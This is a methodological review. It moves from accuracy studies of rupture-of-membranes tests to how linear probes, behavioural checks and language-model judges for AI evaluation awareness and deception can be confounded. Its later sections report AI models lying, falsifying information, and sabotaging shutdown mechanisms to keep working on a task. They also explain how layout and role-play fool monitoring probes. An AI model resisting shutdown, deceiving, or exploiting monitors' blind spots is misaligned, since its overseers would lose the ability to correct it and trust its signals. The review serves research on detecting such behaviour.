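Researchers who know that their standard is imperfect often check the cases in which it disagrees with the new test, a method statisticians call *discrepant analysis*. Cousins and colleagues had seven such cases among their 203 women. They repeated both the bedside tests and AmniSure, and used ultrasound to look for low fluid volume. The published percentages are consistent with only one remaining error, a missed rupture, so the retesting must have settled the other six disagreements in AmniSure's favour. AmniSure's agreement with the standard rose from 96.6%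 to 99.5%.

Some or all of those six corrections may have been right, but the procedure could only improve the strip's score. A disagreement counts as an error for the new test, and retesting either leaves it as an error or turns it into a success. Agreements count as successes, and nobody checks whether both tests were wrong.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 women have a rupture. The strip misses 20 of them, so its true sensitivity is 90%. The bedside tests miss 40, including 18 of the 20 that the strip misses, because those 18 women have very little fluid. For simplicity, neither method gives false positives, and the retest is always right.

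| Strip | Bedside tests | Women with a rupture | How the study counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 158 | Rupture, detected by the strip |
| Positive | Negative | 22 | Retested: rupture, detected by the strip |
| Negative | Positive | 2 | Retested: rupture, missed by the strip |
| Negative | Negative | 18 | Intact membranes |

The study would count 182 ruptures, of which the strip detected 180, and report a sensitivity of 98.9% instead of the true 90%. Even a perfect retest would not correct this, because the 18 women whose ruptures both methods missed would not be retested. If the two methods' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about four of the same ruptures, and the reported sensitivity would have been 92%. The bias therefore depends mainly on shared errors, which the procedure cannot detect.

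Comparing two strips in this way is riskier still, because they are more likely to be wrong together. Igbinosa and colleagues tested 111 women with two brands of protein strip and did an extra examination only if the brands disagreed. If a swab picked up too little fluid, both strips could be negative, and the woman would not have had the extra examination. Also examining a random sample of the women whose strips agreed would show how common such errors are.

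### Composite reference standards

Another approach is to apply a *composite reference standard* to every woman, combining the results of several tests by a rule fixed in advance. It avoids treating disagreements specially, but its accuracy depends on the tests and the rule.

Rogers and colleagues sent samples to an outside laboratory for three tests: a measurement of IGFBP-1 and alpha-fetoprotein, the AmniSure strip, and a repeat of ROM Plus. They diagnosed a rupture if all three were positive and intact membranes if all three were negative. The first test detects the same proteins as ROM Plus, and the third is ROM Plus itself. Statisticians call the resulting error *incorporation bias*, because the test under study helps determine the diagnosis it is judged against.

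This rule can reveal only some of ROM Plus's mistakes. ROM Plus gave three false positives, and in each of those women the repeat test was negative. These were random errors, perhaps from a misread line or a poor sample. If a woman's membranes were intact but her vaginal fluid always triggered ROM Plus, her repeat test would be positive too. The rule could then never classify her membranes as intact, so her false positive would not appear in the results. The rule could, however, expose any of the fern test's errors, and that test was wrong in 14 of the 67 women.

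The composite also left out the eight women who had too little fluid for the laboratory tests. Some of them may have had the small leaks that are hardest to diagnose.

A better composite would combine different types of evidence, such as fluid volume on ultrasound, repeated examinations over several days, and the state of the membranes when labour begins. It would exclude the test under study, and the people applying the rule would not know that test's result. The diagnosis in the Tehran study came closest to this. Its weakness is the delay, because a rupture after the test would count as one the test should have detected.

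### Latent class models

Statisticians have also tried to work without a reference standard. They use a *latent class model*, which treats each woman's true state as unknown. They fit it using only the number of women with each combination of test results, to find the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain those numbers.

The tests' accuracy can be estimated without knowing the true state only if the results provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two tests can give four combinations of results, but the four shares must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the base rate. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter's solution, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), was to give both tests to two groups of people with different base rates. The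 second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its base rate, which makes six of each. Giving three tests to a single group also works, because it provides seven numbers for seven unknowns.

One of the method's two assumptions is that, if there are two groups, each test is equally accurate in both. For the bedside tests, comparing women in labour with women who are not would break this assumption, because de Haan and colleagues found that the fern test was far more accurate in labour. The comparison would otherwise be a natural choice, since ruptures are more common in labour.

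The other assumption is conditional independence, which fails in the earlier example because semen makes both nitrazine and the fern test positive in 3% of the women with intact membranes. Suppose all 1,000 women in that example also take a third test that semen does not affect, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The table shows the estimates a latent class model would produce from the three sets of results.

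| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a rupture | 10% | 14% |
| False-positive rate of nitrazine | 17% | 14% |
| False-positive rate of the fern test | 6% | 3% |
| Sensitivity of the third test | 80% | 62% |

The model estimates the other three values correctly. Because nitrazine and the fern test agree so often, it attributes much of their agreement to ruptures and overestimates the number of ruptures. Both tests, which can give false positives when semen is present, therefore appear more accurate than they are. The third test appears less accurate than it is, because it is negative in most of the women who test positive on the other two because of semen.

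The model's estimates also predict exactly the number of women with each combination of results, so a researcher who checked the fit would find nothing wrong. Estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven numbers in the data, which leaves no information to test the assumption.

Vacek reported in 1985 that tests with positively related errors look more accurate than they are when a model assumes independence. Including the covariances between errors in the model can correct this, but each one is another unknown, so researchers need more tests, more groups of patients, or outside estimates of some of the values. Even that may not be enough, because models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data about equally well and still give different error rates, as Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*.

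Latent class models are therefore most useful when chemistry or biology gives good reasons to think that the tests fail independently, since the models themselves cannot provide those reasons.

### Testing a strip in doubtful cases

*Comparison of placental alpha microglobulin-1 in vaginal fluid with intra-amniotic injection* addresses ACOG's objection by using the dye test as its standard. The study enrolled women who had symptoms of a rupture but no obvious leak from the cervix, and whose diagnosis traditional tests had not confirmed. The dye test showed a rupture in 27 of the 140 women. The PAMG-1 strip detected all 27, although with so few ruptures its true sensitivity could be as low as 87%. Its specificity was about 99%, or roughly one false positive among the 113 women with intact membranes.

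This is the best evidence that the strip works in the women who need it. At the false-positive rates that ACOG cites for labour, the study would have had 21 to 34 false positives. The contrast suggests that labour makes a positive strip unreliable, and that a doubtful diagnosis alone does not. Dye and PAMG-1 can both fail to appear if a leak has temporarily stopped, so the study may have missed some ruptures. But the dye test does not depend on the acidity, salt or protein content of the vaginal fluid, so using it removes most of the circularity.

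Reviews that pool all the available studies do not separate evidence of this quality from the rest. In an abstract in *Poster Session 2* (2026), Burra, Bronner and colleagues averaged the results of 15 studies and found that every type of protein test was more sensitive and more specific than standard clinical evaluation. Yet a positive result from standard evaluation was the most likely to be correct. These findings could not all hold in women with the same base rate of rupture, so the averages must mix groups in which ruptures were more and less common. The researchers reasonably suggest using both kinds of evaluation together, but their averages do not show how accurate that would be.

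In 2018, the FDA warned against using a strip on its own. The reports behind that warning, including the 13 fetal deaths, cannot show how often strips fail, because nobody knows how many women had the test.

Relying on the strip alone is still dangerous, because the same negative result can leave very different chances of a rupture. With AmniSure's pooled accuracy, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. If a woman's history and examination suggest a 20% chance of a rupture, a negative strip lowers it to less than 1%. But if she has described a sudden gush and the clinician can see a pool of fluid, her chance may be 90% before the test, and a negative strip would still leave it at 23%.

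## Finding out what deceives a probe or a behavioural check

Chemistry explains most of what causes false results in the bedside tests, so clinicians can predict many of their errors. Probes are harder to check because researchers choose the training examples, but a fitting procedure finds whatever difference in the activations best separates them. To learn what that difference is, researchers have to test the probe on cases designed to make it fail. Behavioural checks need similar tests, since a model can make a false statement for many reasons besides an intent to deceive.

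### How researchers build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token in each layer.

To build a linear probe, researchers first collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs, each with the same task worded once as a request for help and once as part of a test. Pairs for deception probes are often instructions. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs an instruction to answer truthfully with an instruction to tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings.

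Next, the researchers run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one layer. They often take the activations from the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

They then look for a *direction*, a list of weights that separates the two sets. The simplest method is to average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they predict the labels as well as possible. In either case, the probe's score for a new prompt is a weighted sum of its activations:

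score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here each h is an activation and each w is its weight. Logistic regression also adds a constant.

The last step is to choose a cut-off, usually by checking how many false alarms it gives on examples without the property. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure to deceive, shows how much this choice matters. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something when the cut-off gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the cut-off gave false alarms on 1%.

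### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each prompt. The first is 1 for a test and 0 for an ordinary request. The second is 4 if the prompt has the layout of a quiz and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers train a probe on tests with a quiz layout (1, 4) and ordinary requests in a chatty style (0, 0). Subtracting the average for the requests from the average for the tests gives weights of 1 and 4, so the tests score 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 and the requests score 0. With a cut-off halfway between them, at 8.5, the probe classifies all of these prompts correctly.

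An ordinary request with a quiz layout (0, 4) would score 16, so the probe would wrongly mark it as a test. A test written as casual conversation (1, 0) would score only 1, so the probe would miss it. The researchers would not discover either error by testing the probe on more prompts like those it was trained on.

Concern about what probes measure goes back at least to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might succeed by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, even if the activations contained no information about grammar.

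Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks* to measure how much a probe could memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe can do well only by memorising. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its *selectivity*.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity (percentage points) |
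|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are similarly accurate on the real tags, but the larger neural network can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. This favours simple probes, although even the linear probe memorised a lot.

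*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference is too strong if something else, such as the prompt's layout, accompanies the property in every example. The activations record layout too, so a probe that detects layout instead of the property could still have high selectivity, because it could do badly on random labels and very well on the real ones.

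A better control tests for the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they must have detected more than position.

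### Separating the purpose of a prompt from its layout

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether evaluation-awareness probes make the errors in the two-number example. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts, which combined two purposes with two layouts:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
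| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations |

Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems without mentioning a test. The rewritten requests are *negative controls*, cases that contain a suspected confounder but are known to lack the hidden state.

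Devbunova also removed two other possible clues. The benchmark questions were typically about twice as long as the user requests, so Devbunova selected requests with a similar spread of lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of those two sets. Some rewritten requests also contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in, which made the probe look better than it was. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe marked 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, compared with 94–95% afterwards.

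The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form user requests, as in earlier research. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each set that each probe marked as evaluations, using activations from layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
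|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and wrong on nearly all the others. Among prompts with a benchmark layout, it flagged 98.8% of real tests and 94.5% of prompts that were not tests. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so a positive result is almost no evidence that the prompt is a real test. The results were nearly the same at every layer reported. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout produced almost no false positives, so the probe was responding to rigid templates rather than formal language.

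Training on all four sets cut false positives to 7.2% and raised the likelihood ratio to about 14. The two-number example shows why this can work. With all four kinds of prompt, the average is (1, 2) for tests and (0, 2) for ordinary requests. Subtracting the second from the first gives weights of 1 and 0, so layout no longer affects the score.

The study covers one fairly small model, and some of its datasets are only stand-ins. For example, the first line of a MuTual dialogue may give a model no hint that it comes from a test. The labels record where a prompt came from rather than what the model recognised. A quiz-style request might really convince a model that it is being tested.

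The success of the second probe is less certain than the failure of the first. All of the ordinary prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, began as ShareGPT requests, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the kinds of things ShareGPT users ask about. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sets, which would not reveal this. Testing it on ordinary requests from a different source would help to check.

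The second probe may not detect evaluations in general. Neither probe marked as an evaluation any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety. These prompts resemble what a malicious user might type, so the model may not have recognised them as tests either.

Donnelly and colleagues controlled for layout differently. For six of their ten probes, the positive examples were sentences in which a model first remarked that it was being tested. The negative examples were sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that contained no such remark. This removes layout as an explanation, but a probe trained this way could still learn to detect any talk about tests.

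### Harmless falsehoods

Deception probes have a similar problem with statements that are false but deceive nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained with facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other with role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Every example in the new tests was labelled honest, so any positive result was a false positive.

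| Harmless task | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, or an actor reciting a character's lie | 87–100% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a character's lie | Below 36% for both probes |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, factual errors or the topic of deception, rather than to an intent to deceive. The difference in scores between reciting a lie and translating it suggests that framing matters as well as content. However, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over the whole reply, so the explanatory remarks in their sample paraphrase and translation may have diluted the signal. The alien persona may also have been an easier test, since the alien in the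 printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country. The researchers caution that other probes and models might behave differently.

False positives like these matter when a developer sets the cut-off on neutral examples. Suppose a probe gives false alarms in 1% of plain honest conversations and 90% of honest conversations that involve fiction or sarcasm. If 5% of honest conversations involve fiction or sarcasm, the overall false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 5.5%, which is more than five times the 1% the developer expected.

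Whether these results are errors depends on what the probe is for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant, even if the model is playing a character who believes it, on the grounds that users see the same false claim either way. By that definition, the false claim about the human eye that a model makes while playing a medieval peasant is a lie, and a probe should detect it. Developers have to decide which hidden state they want to confirm before they can choose negative controls for it.

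Even with this broader definition, many probes failed. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false answers they gave as characters such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the two well, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a character, and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. When they placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than chance.

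Obedience was another confounder. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so a probe meant to detect dishonesty can detect disobedience instead. To separate the two, the researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They paired a true answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers as more truthful. The exception had ranked answers backwards in two of the other tests.

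Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on a set of facts that included questions the model was instructed to answer wrongly. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It also had perfect scores on tests for obedience and two other confounders, as expected, because its training examples were designed to remove those confounders. However, passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a probe works. In another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on all three confounder tests, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something the researchers had not identified was still affecting its results.

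### When two labels are identical

Sometimes the training data cannot show which of two properties a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally that number and tell a rival the other one.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, using the secret number as the label. The answer that the game prescribes is always the same number, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have exactly the same training data. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the true number and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so the same probe's two AUROCs must add up to 1:

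AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The activations still contained the truth, since a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals identified the true number perfectly from them. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

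The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison was not entirely fair. It may also have read a copy of the number in the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. In that version, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but was perfect in later layers, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation there.

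The remedy requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer who has never caught a model lying may not have any. Testing a probe on additional honest conversations is no substitute. With one version of the instructions, two probes were perfect on conversations with allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions can have a similar problem. Their label records whether the model received an instruction to lie, which may not match whether it lied. If researchers use each instruction equally often, in situations where obeying the dishonest one means lying, the two labels agree at this rate:

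agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to lie]

In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to be dishonest, so its behaviour matched the instruction in 78.5% of cases. The other 21.5% could show whether a probe had learned to detect the instruction or the lying. If a model always obeys, there are no such cases.

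Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their instruction probe on true facts that they had inserted as the model's replies. Its training data therefore contained instructions to be dishonest but no lies. This may help explain why the probe reacted to sarcasm and "wrong answers only", since those prompts also ask for something untrue.

### What deceives a behavioural check

Layout can mislead the standard probe, and asking a model whether it is being tested is prone to the same error. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify Devbunova's four sets of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491, about chance, on the four sets. It correctly labelled more than 90% of the real benchmark questions as tests, but it also mislabelled nearly all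 the rewritten requests as tests.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal is more reliable than the answers. On a different dataset, rewording the prompts cut one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the probe did not depend on the exact wording. But the test reworded both kinds of prompt without swapping their layouts, so the probe could still have relied on some other difference between them.

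Role-play and obedience can confound behavioural checks for deception too. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.4% of the time when lying was merely useful and 87.5% when its instructions told it to deceive. A check using only the second situation would mostly measure how well the model follows instructions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.1% and 85.9%, so obedience explains less of its lying. The prompts telling the models to deceive also assigned a deceptive role and gave worked examples, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference.

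Researchers can also vary whose interests the lie serves. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays a trader, Alpha, who must report the reasons for a trade. One rule determines whether Alpha gains by naming a non-public source, and another determines whether doing so raises or lowers the model's own score in the experiment. In two of the four combinations, the rules favour opposite reports, so the model's choice can help show whether it is acting on Alpha's interests or pursuing its own score.

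A false statement may also be an honest mistake. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, warns that faulty code or a failed test does not establish deception, and that researchers must not assume an agent knew something it could not see. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, an existing test, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposed to be lying about. One prompt asked the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation without mentioning that nobody had made the donation. A model that did so would have failed the check without knowing that the certificate was false.

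### Ambiguous instructions in shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the task.

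A model might resist shutdown because it is unsure whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown is more important, even though the resistance looks like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority.

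Clearer instructions did not have the same effect on every model. Palisade also tried stronger wording, including a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not always end it. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

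Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for Gemini's behaviour in this test, but not for all the resistance in other models. The remaining cases don't establish self-preservation, because a model that puts too much weight on finishing its task would behave the same way. A useful control would be to announce the shutdown after the model has submitted its final answer, when resistance could not be an attempt to finish the task.

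### How the judge changes the result

Many behavioural checks use a second language model as a judge to score the answers. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the judge's settings affect the result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, then collected its answers to eight open-ended questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. Coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned.

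The table shows the share of coherent answers that counted as misaligned under different settings. The model's answers were the same each time.

| Judge | Score used | Scores of exactly 30 excluded | Scores of exactly 30 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single most likely number | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Average weighted by probability | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single number | 8.0% | 12.9% |

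The measured rate more than tripled, from 3.7% to 12.9%, without any change in the model being tested. The cut-off matters so much because the judge scored many answers at exactly 30. Averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, avoids that problem because the average rarely falls exactly on the cut-off, but it doesn't remove the differences between judges.

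The training data in this experiment also served as a negative control. Researchers use the same kind of check to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly more generally. Gupta and colleagues cite a misaligned-answer rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code, while their own model reached 5.9% after training on harmless opinions. It would be unwise to compare the two figures closely because of the judge's effect, but a researcher who tested only the model trained on bad code could easily blame the code for an effect that other unusual training data might also produce.

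A poor scoring method can also hide real effects. Nayan and colleagues tested whether describing a harmful request as hypothetical, real or part of an evaluation changed how often models complied. They found one statistically significant effect in 140 comparisons when they scored the answers by searching for keywords, and 21 when they used a language-model judge. To check that the procedure itself did not create differences, they ran identical harmless prompts under different labels. The results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83.

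### Controls for each confounder

The table matches each confounder with a control that can expose it. Most are negative controls, but the ones for instructed deception and unclear priorities remove the suspected confounder to test whether the behaviour stops.

| Check | Possible confounder | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe | Quiz layout | Ordinary requests rewritten as quiz questions |
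| Evaluation-awareness probe | Source of the training prompts | Ordinary requests from a new source |
| Asking the model if it is being tested | Quiz layout | Ordinary requests rewritten as quiz questions |
| Deception probe | Openly false statements | Sarcasm or a game of "wrong answers only" |
| Deception probe | Role-play | An actor reciting a character's lie |
| Deception probe | An instruction to lie | True answers given despite the instruction |
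| Deception probe | Disobedience | True answers that break a formatting rule |
| Deception scenario | Instructed deception | The same scenario without the instruction |
| Deception scenario | Missing information | A task in which the model cannot know that its claim is false |
| Shutdown test | Unclear priorities | A statement that allowing shutdown comes first |
| Misalignment test after extra training | Any unusual training data | A model trained on unusual but harmless data |
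| Language-model judge | Choice of judge or cut-off | Answers that people have confirmed are harmless, scored with each setting |

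## Combining probes and behavioural checks of a model

Few checks pass every control, so a developer who needs a verdict on a model will usually run several and see whether they agree. Five kinds are available:

- probes trained on different sets of prompts
- the model's behaviour in several different situations
- self-report, in which the model answers questions about itself
- the model's written reasoning, searched for remarks about tests or plans to mislead
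- outside judges, either people or other language models, who read the transcript

Many of the errors that these checks share come from how researchers built the checks. Two checks may rely on the same training prompts, react to the same surface format, or learn from labels from the same language model. The table lists errors that some pairs of checks could share.

| Pair of checks | Possible shared error |
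|---|---|
| Two probes trained on the same prompts | Anything that accompanies the property in those prompts |
| Evaluation-awareness probe and asking the model | Quiz layout |
| Deception probe and a scenario that assigns a role | Role-play or obedience |
| Probe and the language model that labelled its training data | The labelling model's mistakes |
| Two language-model judges | Similar training, or the same ambiguous cases |
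| Self-report and written reasoning | Training that shapes how the model describes itself |
| Self-report and a language-model judge | The same idea of how a good assistant behaves |

### Varying the wording of a probe's training prompts

Researchers build an evaluation-awareness probe from prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't, and they can word both in many ways. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters. The study paired six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, for 36 combinations, or framings. The task text was identical in all of them.

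For each framing, Noël subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from those for tests, and used the resulting direction to score 400 other prompts. A model's score was the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël did this for four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

Researchers have used this kind of score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two earlier studies reached opposite answers. Noël could produce either answer by changing the framing. The correlation between model size and score was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Three framings that used the same wording for the test and differed only in their wording for ordinary use gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

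A correlation across four models is normally too unstable to mean much. But for each framing, Noël found similar trends in separate halves of the 400 prompts, so the choice of prompts does not explain the differences between framings. In two other model families, the direction of the trend also depended on the framing.

Noël then used *generalizability theory*, a method from psychology that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. Most of the rest came from framings affecting models differently, so the models' ranking changed with the framing.

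The theory provides a reliability coefficient, which estimates how consistently a measurement would rank the models if someone repeated it with new framings and new test items:

reliability = M ÷ (M + F/k + I/n + R/kn)

M is the variance due to real differences between models. F is the variance from framings that rank the models differently, I is the variance from test items that do the same, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses *k* framings and *n* sets of items. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would always be the same, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80.

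Suppose M, I and R are each 1 and F is 9. With one framing and one set of items, the reliability is 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08. Using ten sets of items raises it only to 0.10, because the 9 in the denominator stays the same. Using ten framings instead raises it to 0.33. Noël's estimates for the Qwen2.5 models follow the same pattern:

| Measurement | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One framing, one set of items | 0.018 |
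| One framing, unlimited items | 0.021 |
| Unlimited framings, limited items | 0.541 |

Repeating a test helps only if the repeats vary whatever is causing the error. Scoring thousands of extra prompts with the same framing makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove the framing's effect. Similarly, a second swab from the same woman can correct for a badly prepared slide but not for the effect of semen.

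Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.80 if the models really differ as much as their published scores do. This assumption is generous for Qwen2.5, because the published scores of the four models span 0.102, while their averages over all 36 framings span only 0.023. In another family, OLMo-2, the measured differences between models were large enough that ten framings would be enough.

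The exact coefficients are uncertain because they come from few models. Across the three families, reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, all far below 0.80. Noël also designed the framings to differ, so a more uniform set might have given more consistent results. The study tests a way of comparing models, so its results do not establish whether the models recognise tests.

Averaging over framings cannot remove an error that all of them share. In the 400 prompts Noël scored, the tests were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built probes from one earlier study's prompts with the labels scrambled, so that the probes' directions carried no information about testing. These probes still reached 70–116% of that study's published scores. A developer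 could therefore have dozens of probes that agree because they all respond to the prompts' format.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

Another way to vary probes is to train each on a different form of the same behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes probes for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies. The researchers trained each probe on a pair of instructions, one honest and one asking for that kind of deception, then tested every probe on artificial examples of all 16 kinds.

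The researchers conclude that the probes partly detect a common signal of deceptive intent. If each probe detected only its own kind of deception, it should have come first on the matching test. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance.

Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84–0.97, so a developer learns little more when all six flag a conversation than when one does. Seven control probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking and role-play, formed a separate group. This is some evidence that the signal shared by the six is more than a reaction to unusual instructions.

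Probes can be highly correlated without sharing errors, because accurate probes also agree with each other. The reported correlation covers honest and deceptive examples together. Finding shared false positives would require calculating it among the honest examples alone.

The researchers also trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect performance. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used in training. In a second, larger model, wording explained 71.0%. The researchers tried only three layers, so the choice of layer might have mattered more across a wider range. Still, someone using a probe as a second check would do better to change the instructions than to collect more facts.

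Using different instructions can also improve detection. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of deception examples, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each set gave 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose before knowing what kind of lie a model will tell.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

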